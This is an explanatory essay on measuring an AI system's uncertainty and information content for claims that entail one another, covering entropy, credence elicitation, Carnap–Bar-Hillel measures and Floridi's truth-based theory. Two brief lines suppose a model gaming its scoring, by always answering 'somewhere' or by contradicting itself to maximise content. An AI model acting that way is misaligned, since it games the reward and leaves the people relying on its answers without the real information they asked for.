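# Measuring an AI system's uncertainty over claims that entail one another

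## Claims that entail one another, and four things one might measure

A language model is an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next. People who rely on its answers often want to know how sure it is of them, so that they can check the doubtful ones. Researchers have proposed many measures of this uncertainty, most borrowed from probability theory and information theory. The common measures start from a list of rival answers, exactly one of which is right. Many ordinary answers do not form such a list. If a person was born in Paris, "Paris", "France" and "Europe" are all correct answers to where they were born.

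Suppose someone asks a model where a certain person was born, and the model divides its confidence among four cities: Paris 0.50, Lyon 0.25, Milan 0.15 and Cairo 0.10. A real model would also give some confidence to other places, but four cities keep the arithmetic short. "France" includes Paris and Lyon, so it has 0.75. "Europe" also includes Milan, so it has 0.90, and "somewhere" includes all four cities, so it has 1.

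### Entailment, partitions and coherence

A claim, or proposition, is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. Here, "Paris" means the claim that the person was born in Paris. One claim entails another if the second is true in every possible case in which the first is true. "Paris" entails "France", "France" entails "Europe", and "Europe" entails "somewhere". These examples take actual geography as fixed, so the possible cases include only those in which Paris is in France and France is in Europe. A claim that entails another is the stronger of the two.

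The four cities are the finest answers, the most specific ones the question distinguishes. They form a partition because they exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The countries France, Italy and Egypt form a coarser partition of the same possibilities. "Paris", "France" and "Europe" do not form a partition, because they overlap and none of them covers Cairo.

A credence is the probability that a person or system gives to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats a claim as the set of possibilities in which it is true. Under its additivity rule, the credence in a claim equals the sum of the credences in those possibilities. Credences are coherent if they fit a single probability distribution over the most specific answers.

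Additivity explains why a stronger claim can never be more probable than one it entails. Let A entail B. The cases in which B is true are then the cases in which A is true plus those, if any, in which B is true without A:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). For "Paris" and "France", the sum is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, where 0.25 is the probability of "Lyon".

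A well-known argument for coherence uses bets. An agent might have credence 0.60 in "Paris" but only 0.50 in "France", and so 0.50 in "outside France". If its credences set the prices it will accept, the agent will pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if the birthplace is Paris, and $50 for a bet that returns $100 if the birthplace is outside France. At most one of the bets can pay, so the agent spends $110 to get back $100 or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two worries about such arguments. A confident person may dislike betting, and avoiding a loss of money is a practical reason for coherence, where one might want a reason to do with truth. Some philosophers therefore argue from accuracy instead, claiming that for any incoherent set of credences, another set is closer to the truth however things turn out.

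### Entropy needs a partition

Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is the average of minus log probability over a partition. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For the four cities the terms are 0.50, 0.50, 0.41 and 0.33, which add up to 1.74 bits. The total would be 0 if one city had all the credence, and 2 bits, the maximum for four answers, if each city had 0.25.

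Entropy can handle several levels of detail, provided that each level is a partition. The question "which country?" has credences 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so its entropy is 1.05 bits. Once the country is known, the city is uncertain only if the country is France. That has probability 0.75, and the French cities then have credences of two thirds and one third, so the choice of city adds 0.69 bits on average. The total is again 1.74 bits.

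The formula runs into problems when it combines claims from different levels. Putting in 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, for "Paris", "France" and "Europe", gives 0.95. This number is not an average, because the weights add up to 2.15. It also depends on how the list is written. Adding an entry for "the capital of France", with credence 0.50, raises it to 1.45, although the model's opinion hasn't changed. Dividing each credence by 2.15, so that the weights add up to 1, is worse, because this kind of rescaling can give maximum uncertainty to a model that has none. A model that is certain of Paris has credence 1 in all three claims. Rescaling reduces each to one third, and the formula returns 1.58 bits, the highest possible value for three answers.

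This problem arises when grading language models' answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, assume that all the correct answers to a question have the same meaning, so exactly one class of answers is right. The grading instructions in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) are looser: an answer can be more or less specific than the reference as long as it still answers the question. Under that rule, "Paris" and "France" can both be right, so the classes' probabilities of being right no longer add up to 1.

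### Four quantities

At least four different things go by the name of uncertainty or information, or get mixed up with them.

Claim uncertainty is one minus the credence in a claim. It is 0.50 for "Paris" and 0.10 for "Europe". In the 1970s, Adams and Levine used "uncertainty" for a property of single propositions, in work on how doubt about an argument's premises affects doubt about its conclusion.

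The uncertainty of a question depends on the whole distribution over the finest answers, and Shannon entropy is the usual measure of it. It can change while the uncertainty of the leading answer stays the same. If the model moved all its credence in Milan and Cairo to Lyon, "Paris" would keep its 0.50, but the entropy would fall from 1.74 bits to 1. The two kinds of uncertainty are easily given the same name. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* has entropy in its title, but one of its prompts defines uncertainty as "the probability that your answer would be wrong". In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) distinguish scores for one particular response from scores for the whole distribution of responses, then rank seven popular scores, of both kinds, by how well each one picks out correct responses. This comparison is fair if the only aim is to catch errors, but it doesn't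 show that the scores measure the same thing.

Content is how much a claim rules out. "Paris" rules out three of the four cities, and "Europe" rules out only one. Content and claim uncertainty both grow as claims get stronger, so they are easy to confuse, but only uncertainty changes with evidence. After the model reads the birth certificate, its uncertainty about "Paris" may drop to zero, but "Paris" still rules out the same three cities.

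Incoherence is a property of a set of reported credences. Credences of 0.60 for "Paris" and 0.50 for "France" are each acceptable alone, but no probability distribution fits both, because anyone born in Paris was born in France. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. High credences in both claims can be coherent, but they are badly wrong if the person was born in Cairo.

| Claim | Credence | Claim uncertainty | Cities ruled out |
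|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| France | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Europe | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Somewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Paris and Cairo | 0 | 1 | 4 |

### Getting a credence from a language model

The example takes the credences as given, but with a real model someone has to obtain them. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three usual methods for obtaining credences. They consider it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that any of the methods would reliably reveal them.

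The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gave the model the question and its own answer, asked for a score from 0 to 100 and divided it by 100. This method works with any model that outputs text, as Lin, Hilton and Evans noted in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). According to Matta and colleagues, it assumes that the model has accurate insight into its own state and can turn that insight into a well-calibrated number, one that agrees with how often such answers are true. Keeling and Street object that the number is itself randomly sampled, so the same model might have given a different one. The number also depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) held the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked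 two models to rate them again under equivalent wordings. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Another method, P(True), calculates the credence from token probabilities. The experimenter shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also assumes that the probability of a word is the credence in a claim, and Keeling and Street find no principle to justify this. A model can agree by producing "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and one can add the probabilities of those words. But it may also put 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

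The remaining method measures agreement among samples. The experimenter asks the same question many times and takes the share of samples that give an answer as the model's credence in it. This assumes that the frequencies with which a model generates its answers match its credences in them, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness. Nothing guarantees that match, because the frequencies depend partly on settings that the user controls, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. If each city is a single token, the model in the example names Paris in 50% of samples at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared and then rescaled, so Paris rises to 72% and the entropy of the answers falls from 1.74 bits to 1.19. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5, and Ilia and Aziz at 1. Keeling and Street regard temperature 1, with no tokens excluded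 from sampling, as the least distorting choice, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal credences. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. Meyer and colleagues drew three further samples per question, and all three repeated the original error in four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight.

When one claim entails another, counting only matching answers can give the wrong credence. Out of 100 samples, 50 might name Paris and 25 Lyon, with none answering "France". Counting matching answers would put the credence in "France" at 0, when the correct figure is 0.75. The experimenter has to count every sample that entails "France". The results for a single question are then automatically coherent, because each is a share of the same 100 samples. Stated numbers and P(True) come from a separate query for each claim, so they are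 not guaranteed to be coherent.

More recent evidence supports stated probabilities more than Keeling and Street did. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the best models it could, and a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from many answers. Weaker models did much worse. This suggests that asking a strong model is a reasonable way to learn its credence in one claim. But each case concerned a single yes-or-no fact, so the experiment did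 not test whether credences in "Paris" and "France" would be coherent with each other. Other work gives reason to doubt that they would. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in probabilities estimated from a model's internal representations, and Matta and colleagues found frequent violations of the entailment rule.

### Five tests for a measure

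A measure of uncertainty or content for nested claims should meet five conditions, where they apply, regardless of where the credences come from.

1. Equivalent claims get equal values. "Paris" and "the capital of France" should not differ.
2. Values follow entailment in the right direction. From "Paris" to "France", a credence may rise or stay level but never fall, while claim uncertainty and content may fall or stay level but never rise.
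3. Adding an entailed claim to a list does not change the uncertainty of the question. Anyone who lists the four cities has already settled the credences in "France" and "Europe".
4. The uncertainty of the question is zero only when the question is settled. Certainty about "Europe" is not enough if the city is still open.
5. Tautologies, which are true in every possible case, and contradictions, which are true in none, get values that one can defend.

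Claim uncertainty does well on the conditions that concern single claims. Equivalent claims have equal probability, so they have equal uncertainty. A claim is also never more uncertain than a claim that entails it. This follows from a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013): the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the summed uncertainties of its premises. With "Paris" as the only premise and "France" as the conclusion, the theorem gives 0.25 ≤ 0.50. "Somewhere" gets 0, as it should. The contradiction "both Paris and Cairo" is awkward because it gets the maximum of 1, although the model is certain that it is false. *Logic and Probability* acknowledges that probability 0 is a kind of certainty but keeps the usage. The value of 1 is defensible if "uncertainty" means the chance of being wrong, but misleading if it means doubt.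 Contradictions are a bigger problem for measures of content, such as those of the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

Shannon entropy over the four cities meets the fourth condition, since it reaches zero only when one city has all the credence. It meets the third only because its definition excludes "France" and "Europe". Adding them anyway raises the result from 1.74 bits to 2.19.

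## Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures of content

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory of communication, which measures how rare a message is among those that a source might send. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, wanted a measure that depends on meaning. They imagined an ideal receiver with a perfect memory who sees every logical consequence of a sentence at once. Such a receiver learns nothing from "17 × 19 = 323". Their theory starts from entailment, so it suits nested claims.

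### Possible states

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census records only whether each person is male or female, and young or old. That makes four combinations per person and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. They call a complete description of one result a state-description, such as "a is a young man, b is a young woman and c is an old woman". Less complete claims are true in several results. "a is female" is true in 32 of the 64, and "a is a young man and b is a young woman" is true in 4, one for each combination that c might have.

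Before choosing any numbers, Carnap and Bar-Hillel require that the information in one sentence includes the information in another if and only if the first sentence entails the second. "Paris" must therefore carry all the information in "France" and some more, because "France" does not entail "Paris". Equivalent sentences must carry the same information.

To meet this requirement, they identified a claim's information with the possibilities it excludes. A content element is the negation of one state-description. In the census, it excludes one of the 64 states, so only a tautology is weaker. A claim's content is the set of content elements it entails. "a is a young man and b is a young woman" entails 60.

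Carnap and Bar-Hillel's languages contain only yes-or-no properties that are logically independent. Birthplaces are not independent, since nobody born in Paris was born in Lyon. One can apply the theory to the birthplace example by treating the four cities as the possible states and keeping the geography fixed. The content elements are then "not Paris", "not Lyon", "not Milan" and "not Cairo". "Europe" entails only "not Cairo". "France" also entails "not Milan", and "Paris" adds "not Lyon", so each claim's set of content elements includes the previous claim's set.

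However, inclusion cannot rank every pair of claims. "France" excludes Milan and Cairo, while "Lyon or Milan" excludes Paris and Cairo. Neither set includes the other, so comparing the two claims requires a numerical measure of content.

### Two measures

The number comes from a function m, which gives each possible state a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and m(A) is the total weight of the states in which claim A is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel interpreted m(A) as a logical probability, the probability of A before any evidence. They then defined two measures:

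cont(A) = 1 − m(A)

inf(A) = −log₂ m(A)

The first, cont, is the total weight of the states that the claim excludes. The second, inf, has the same form as Shannon's measure for a single message, but uses logical probability instead of frequency. If each city has a weight of 0.25, the values are as follows.

| Claim | m | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| France | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
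| Europe | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
| Somewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Paris and Cairo | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Under both measures, a claim has at least as much content as any claim it entails, tautologies have zero content, and every other claim has more than zero. The measures rank all claims in the same order, because inf rises whenever cont does. They differ in the sizes of the gaps between claims' scores and in how those scores combine.

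Engineers still use cont. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (Saz and Fekri, 2026) illustrates it with two yes-or-no properties and four equally weighted states. A claim that settles both properties has a cont of 0.75 and a claim that settles one has 0.50, as with "Paris" and "France". *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026) applies the measure to simulated cars, guided by language models, that could transmit only part of what they observed. An average of cont was used to pick the observations most useful for settling the relevant traffic rules, and cars that sent those observations completed ten scenarios without a collision. With uniform selection, every scenario had at least one collision, and there were 16 in total. This is good evidence for choosing observations by their bearing on the task.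 The experiment did not compare cont with Shannon's measure, so it does not show whether cont is better for this purpose.

### When amounts add up

If two claims exclude no state in common, the cont of their conjunction is the sum of their cont values. "Not Cairo" and "not Milan" each have a cont of 0.25, and their conjunction, "France", has 0.50. Their inf values do not add in this way, since 0.415 + 0.415 is 0.83 bits but "France" has 1 bit.

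For inf to be additive, the claims must be independent under m, so that m(A and B) = m(A) × m(B). The logarithm then turns the product into a sum. "France" and "Paris or Milan" each have an m of 0.50, and together they leave only Paris, with 0.25. Their inf values correctly add up to 2 bits. Their cont values add up to 1, although "Paris" has only 0.75. Both claims exclude Cairo, and the sum counts it twice. The general formula subtracts the shared part:

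cont(A and B) = cont(A) + cont(B) − cont(A or B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) says that the cont values of two claims add when the claims have no possible worlds in common. This is correct only if it refers to the worlds that the claims exclude. "Paris" and "Cairo" are never true together, so there is no world in which both hold, yet their cont values add up to 1.5, which is more than any claim can have.

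No measure built from m can satisfy both rules in general. If A and B are independent, the states in which both are false have weight (1 − m(A)) × (1 − m(B)). This is above zero unless one of the claims is a tautology, so apart from that case, independent claims exclude some of the same states. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found both rules plausible and called the clash a "conflict of intuitions". They concluded that people have at least two notions in mind when they talk about an amount of information. *On The Theory of Semantic Information and Communication for Logical Inference* (2024) still treats the existence of two measures as an unresolved issue.

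Suppose that all 64 states in the census example have equal weight and that a receiver learns six independent facts, the sex and age of each person. Each fact adds 1 bit to inf. The first adds 1/2 to cont, the second 1/4, and so on down to 1/64. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought it implausible that a fact should add less merely because the receiver had already heard unrelated ones.

They also considered a series of messages that each exclude one state. Each message adds 1/64 of cont, whether it comes early or late. The first message adds only 0.023 bits of inf, while the 63rd, which reduces two possibilities to one, adds a whole bit. They thought this reasonable as well, since the 63rd message completes the receiver's knowledge of the community. Two claims can also carry more inf together than the sum of their separate amounts, which looks odd at first. In one of their examples, each of two claims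 narrows 64 possible profiles of a person to 32, for 1 bit each. The two sets of 32 share only one profile, so the claims together carry 6 bits. The cont of two claims together never exceeds the sum of their separate amounts.

### What a claim adds to another

The relative content of B given A is the increase that B brings to someone who already has A:

cont(B given A) = cont(A and B) − cont(A) = m(A) − m(A and B)

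inf(B given A) = inf(A and B) − inf(A) = −log₂ [m(A and B) / m(A)]

"Paris" adds 0.25 of cont and 1 bit of inf for someone who already knows "France", but "France" adds nothing on either measure for someone who already knows "Paris". An answer that lists "Paris", "France" and "Europe" therefore has the same content as "Paris" alone. If the claims arrive in the opposite order, "Europe" adds 0.415 bits, "France" 0.585 and "Paris" 1, for the same total of 2 bits. Each claim also adds 0.25 of cont.

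The difference m(A) − m(A and B) is the weight of the states in which A is true and B is false, which are exactly the states that "if A, then B" excludes. Someone who knows that the person was born in France gains as much cont from "if France, then Paris" as from "Paris", because each excludes only Lyon among the remaining possibilities.

The inf measure depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so choosing between two equally weighted cities always adds 1 bit. The cont measure depends on how much of the whole space those cities occupy. Choosing between Paris and Lyon adds 0.25 if there are four equally weighted cities, but only 0.01 if there are a hundred.

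### Informative claims and doubtful claims

Claim uncertainty and cont are both one minus a probability, but claim uncertainty uses the model's credence and cont uses a logical probability. In the example, "Paris" has a claim uncertainty of 0.50 and a cont of 0.75, while "Europe" has 0.10 and 0.25. If the model had no relevant information and gave each city a credence of 0.25, the two measures would agree on every claim, so the more informative a claim was, the more doubtful it would be.

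Given evidence, a claim with more content can be less uncertain than a claim with less. "Paris" has more content than "Milan or Cairo" (0.75 against 0.50), but under the model's actual credences it is less uncertain (0.50 against 0.75). This cannot happen when one claim entails the other, because the more specific claim is at least as likely to be wrong.

The philosopher Karl Popper had already described this inverse relation in 1934. On his account, a theory gives more information about the world the more it forbids. "All planets move in circles" forbids more than "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. The claim about circles is therefore easier to refute and has a lower logical probability. Popper later argued that scientists, who look for content, cannot also aim at high probability, and that if they wanted only to be probably right, they would do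 best to state tautologies. A model rewarded only for being right could likewise answer "somewhere" whenever it was asked where something is.

Popper was more cautious than Carnap and Bar-Hillel about numbers. He compared theories by whether one excludes everything that another excludes, and he thought that any scale covering all statements would be partly arbitrary. He also prized a bold theory only once it had survived serious attempts to refute it. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) objects that inf leaves out this testing, so that correct and incorrect hypotheses provide the same information. The formula does give "Paris" and "Cairo" 2 bits each, wherever the person was born. Ignoring truth would be a serious fault in a measure of what a listener has learned about the world, but it is useful when deciding how specific an answer should be,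 because one has to compare answers before knowing which are true.

### The contradiction paradox

A contradiction such as "both Paris and Cairo" is true in no possible state, so there is no state in which it is true and some other claim is false. It therefore entails every claim, and by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's requirement, its information must include the information in every claim. Its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Philosophers call this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, or the contradiction paradox.

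The result is a theorem of the system, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel state it before they introduce m, so changing the weights cannot remove it. Avoiding the result requires giving up the requirement, limiting it to claims that could be true, or adopting a different notion of entailment.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel admitted that it might seem strange to count a contradiction as the most informative sentence, because no ideal receiver would accept one. They wrote that a "self-contradictory sentence asserts too much; it is too informative to be ..." Information in their sense does not imply truth, so a false sentence can be highly informative.

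This reply works well for ordinary falsehoods. If the person was born in Paris, "Cairo" is wrong, but it could have been right, and believing it gives someone a definite view of where the person was born. The reply works less well for contradictions. "Both Paris and Cairo" excludes every city, so it leaves the listener with no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two worries about the reply: that it allows information to be false, and that it assumes this kind of information explains how informative a sentence is. *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (Coghill, 2025) argues that a well-known solution by the philosopher Luciano Floridi fails, and offers another. The problem is also practical for language models, because a model scored on content alone would get the highest score by contradicting itself.

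### The choice of weights and of language

Any positive weights give tautologies zero content and contradictions the maximum, and give "Paris" more content than "France" and "France" more than "Europe". Most other results depend on the weights. Carnap and Bar-Hillel required m to treat all individuals alike, all basic properties alike, and each property like its negation, but many functions meet these conditions.

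Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked out two ways of weighting the 64 census states. One gives every state equal weight. The other, m*, first divides the weight equally among the 20 possible sets of counts of people of each kind, then splits each share equally among the states that fit. Only one state makes all three people young men, so it gets the full 1/20. Six states make them a young man, an old man and a young woman, so each gets 1/120.

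The choice of weights affects how much information a claim adds. Suppose the receiver knows that a and b are male. With equal weights, the probability that c is male is still 1/2, so "c is male" adds 1 bit. With m*, knowing about a and b raises the probability to 2/3, so the claim adds only 0.585 bits. Equal weights make the calculations easy, but predictions made with them never take experience into account. Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore rejected them as a final method of inductive reasoning but kept them for cases in which experience matters little. Saz and Fekri, who gave equal weight to complete descriptions of the world, note that the choice of system has direct consequences for everything inferred from it. The later work on cars uses a different function that accounts for how often each kind of situation occurs.

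The same freedom exists in the birthplace example, where someone might give equal weight to the three countries instead of the four cities. France would then have a weight of 1/3, split equally between Paris and Lyon. The cont of "Paris" would rise from 0.75 to 0.83 and that of "France" from 0.50 to 0.67, while that of "Milan" would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. "France" would therefore have the same content as "Milan" instead of less.

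The choice of language can matter even more. Paris has 20 districts. If the language has a name for each one, there are 23 finest answers: the 20 districts, Lyon, Milan and Cairo. With equal weights on these answers, the cont of "Paris" drops to 3/23, or 0.13, while that of "Lyon" rises to 22/23, or 0.96. A cont value therefore has little meaning without a list of the possible states and their weights.

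Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought some languages were better than others. They imagined a New Yorker who calls the weather warm above 75°F, cold below 40°F and temperate in between. In San Francisco, nearly every day would be temperate by this standard, so a weather report in these words would convey very little. They suggested moving the boundaries to 50°F and 60°F. The best way to divide up the possibilities therefore depends partly on what the speaker already expects.

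Carnap and Bar-Hillel used very simple languages, which had a finite number of individuals and properties and could not express measurable quantities such as length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentences of English would require infinitely many possible worlds. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later extended the theory to full predicate logic, which can also express relations between individuals. But in infinite systems, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel noted, a claim that is not a tautology can have zero content.

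To apply cont to a language model's answers, one has to supply m from outside. It could be based on statistics, such as how many people are born in each city. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* similarly calculates logical probabilities from statistical ones. The model's own credences are easier to obtain, but with them cont would equal claim uncertainty and so add nothing to it.

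## Floridi's truth-based measure and other answers to the contradiction paradox

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept information separate from truth, which let them accept a contradiction as the most informative claim. Luciano Floridi's *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004) attributes the paradox to this separation. Floridi holds that information must be true, so "false information" is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. Floridi's measure therefore compares a claim with the facts and gives contradictions a value of zero.

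### Distance from the facts

Floridi's example is a world of three objects, each of which can have or lack each of two properties. Like the census, it has 64 possible states, and a complete description of a state has six parts. Floridi assigns every claim a distance from the actual state, negative for false claims and positive for true ones.

If a false claim consists of several parts joined by "and", its distance is minus the share of parts that are wrong:

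distance = −(wrong parts ÷ all parts)

A complete description with one error out of six has a distance of −0.17. A true claim has no wrong parts, but it can be vague, so its distance is the share of possible states that it allows:

distance = allowed states ÷ all states

Floridi also fixes three values directly: 0 for the complete true description, +1 for a tautology and −1 for a contradiction. The value for tautologies agrees with the rule for true claims, since a tautology allows every state. The other two are stipulations, as Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, points out. By the rule for true claims, the complete truth would have a distance of 1/64. The last step turns distance into informativeness:

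informativeness = 1 − distance²

Squaring removes the sign, so a true claim and a false one are equally informative if they are equally far from the facts. Suppose the person in the birthplace example was born in Paris.

| Claim | Distance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 1 |
| France | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Europe | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Somewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Both Paris and Cairo | −1 | 0 |

Under Floridi's measure, as under cont, a stronger true claim never scores lower than a weaker true one, but a contradiction scores the same as a tautology. Floridi explains that a tautology excludes no possibility and a contradiction doesn't describe one.

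Floridi wanted the first steps away from the truth to reduce informativeness the most, but squaring the distance has the opposite effect. In a six-part description, the first error lowers informativeness by only 0.03 and the sixth by 0.31. A second measure, which Floridi calls the quantity of information, does fall fastest near the truth. It comes from the area under the informativeness curve, and for a true claim at distance d it equals 1 − (3d − d³)/2. "Paris" still gets 1, but "France" drops to 0.31 and "Europe" to 0.09.

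### False claims that score well

In the 64-state world, a complete description with one error is false but scores 0.97, while a true claim that allows 35 states scores about 0.70. Floridi lists 35 as one of the possible numbers of states, but the accompanying formula gives 31, for a score of 0.77.

Floridi accepts such results. If there are nine people in a library, "there are ten" is false and "there is someone" is true, but the false claim may be more useful. This is sensible but fits badly with the view that information has to be true. Cevolani notes that Floridi's own measure violates the plainest reading of that view, on which false claims tell us nothing. Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, adds that nothing in the formula separates genuine from apparent informativeness. The requirement of truth is imposed from outside the formula and overrides its scores.

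One could enforce the requirement by using cont for true claims and giving every false claim zero. With equal weights, "Paris" would keep its 0.75, while "Lyon", "Cairo" and the contradiction would all get 0. Cevolani also considers this version but finds it at least as counterintuitive as the paradox, because a near miss then scores no higher than nonsense.

The score of a false claim also depends on how it is divided into parts. If a description answers yes or no for each of the four cities, "Lyon" is wrong about Paris and about Lyon, so it has two errors out of four and scores 0.75, as does "Cairo". If the parts are "in Europe", "in France" and "in Paris", "Lyon" has one error out of three and scores 0.89, while "Cairo" has three and scores 0. With the geography fixed, the two descriptions of "Lyon" are equivalent, so the measure fails the condition that equivalent claims get equal values.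 Floridi's parts are logically independent, but the parts of a claim about a birthplace are not.

The main obstacle to applying Floridi's measure to a language model is that it requires knowledge of the actual state. Floridi assumes "localised omniscience", meaning complete knowledge of the small world in question, such as an examiner has with an answer key. When a model gives Paris a credence of 0.50, that credence doesn't settle whether "France" is a vague truth or a falsehood, so it can't be used to determine which rule applies.

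Even someone who knows all the facts may not know which state of affairs to compare a claim with. Medeiros gives the example "The average European household consumes 4,200 kWh of electricity per year", where no particular household is the average one.

### Coghill's repair

The rule for false claims does not produce the −1 that Floridi assigns to contradictions, which is Coghill's central objection. "Paris and not Paris" has one true part and one false part wherever the person was born, so the rule would give it −0.5 and an informativeness of 0.75. If a contradiction contains both a claim and its negation, one of them is true, so the share of wrong parts can never reach 1. But a description that is wrong in all six parts gets exactly −1, although it could have been true and under Floridi's own conditions only contradictions should get that value.

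Coghill concludes that the theory fails to remove the paradox. This goes too far if one accepts the stipulation, because contradictions then score zero. But the objection shows that the idea of distance does not explain why they score zero.

Coghill also objects that the rule for false claims counts wrong parts, while the rule for true claims counts allowed states. Replacing a single "and" with "or" can turn a description with one error into a true claim that allows three states. Its distance then jumps from −0.17 to +0.05 without passing through 0.

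Coghill's replacement counts states on both sides. For a true claim, the distance is the number of states it allows beyond the actual one, divided by the largest number possible:

distance = (allowed states − 1) ÷ (all states − 1)

Informativeness is again one minus the square of the distance. If Paris is the birthplace, the distances of "Paris", "France", "Europe" and "somewhere" are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the scores are 1, 0.89, 0.56 and 0. The complete truth now gets a distance of 0 without a special rule. Coghill measures false claims along a second axis, at right angles to the first, and gives each one the same distance as its negation. A contradiction is the negation of a tautology, so it also scores 0.

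Because of the symmetry, "Not Paris", the negation of the complete truth, scores 1, as high as "Paris" itself. Coghill defends this with a puzzle about two doors, one hiding a million dollars and the other instant death. There are two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Someone who knows which guard is the liar can learn the right door from either.

This defence works for a listener who already knows that "not Paris" is false and can therefore infer "Paris". People who read a model's answers usually don't know which ones are false, so "not Paris" would mislead them. The measure removes the paradox, but it is no use for judging answers if it cannot distinguish the complete truth from its denial.

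### Must information be true?

Floridi later defended the truth requirement with a linguistic test. "Digital information" can be split into two claims, that something is information and that it is digital. According to Floridi, "false information" cannot be split this way, because calling something false means it is not information. The philosopher Lundgren, who argues that information need not be true, reports the objection that this test begs the question, since it works only for people who already feel that "the earth has two moons" is not information.

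Lundgren also offers counterexamples. When two witnesses contradict each other, a jury would normally say that it has received information from both and that some of it is false. On Floridi's view, the jury could not say which testimony was information until it had decided whom to believe. Likewise, no one could say whether a weather forecast was information until they knew if it had come true. But ordinary usage is mixed, since people also tend to accept that anyone who has the information that something is true knows that it is true.

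The truth requirement also leads to a version of the liar paradox. The paradox arises from the sentence "This is not semantic information", assuming it meets every other condition for being information. If the sentence is true, it also meets the truth requirement, so it is information and therefore false. If it is false, it fails the requirement, so it is not information and therefore true. Lundgren considers this a strong but not decisive argument against the requirement.

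Lundgren answers the contradiction paradox by separating being information from being informative. A false statement can be information without informing anyone, so a contradiction can be information without being highly informative, or informative at all. Fresco and Michael (2016) argue similarly in *Information and veridicality* that the paradox seems paradoxical only to someone who makes at least one of three mistakes: treating "information" and "informativeness" as synonyms, treating logic as a theory of inference, or thinking that every valid inference is rational. The last two matter because a contradiction entails every claim. Someone who notices that they believe both "Paris" and "Cairo" should give up at least one of the two beliefs rather than infer whatever they like.

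The distinction explains how Carnap and Bar-Hillel could be right about logical strength even if they were wrong about what people learn, but it does not provide a way to measure informativeness. Lundgren allows that informativeness may depend on truth and suggests that Floridi's formula might work for the technical part, but using it would bring back the difficulties with that formula.

Medeiros doubts that the distinction can rescue the truth requirement either. When a false claim is useful, Floridi usually replies that the information lies in some true part of it. Physicists rely on the ideal gas model even though it is false of every real gas, and Medeiros argues that the model cannot be split into a true part and a false part.

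### A logic that tolerates contradictions

Paraconsistent logics drop the classical rule that a contradiction entails every claim. Gorsky (2018), in *The Dissolution of Bar-Hillel–Carnap Paradox by Semantic Information Theory*, rebuilds cont and inf on such a logic. For each basic sentence, either it holds, its negation holds, or both do. With k basic sentences, this gives 3ᵏ possible states instead of 2ᵏ, and contradictory descriptions are true in some of them.

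With a single sentence P and three equally weighted states, "P and not P" is true in one state, so its cont is 0.67 and its inf is 1.58 bits. Gorsky concludes that the paradox disappears, because a contradiction no longer carries infinite information.

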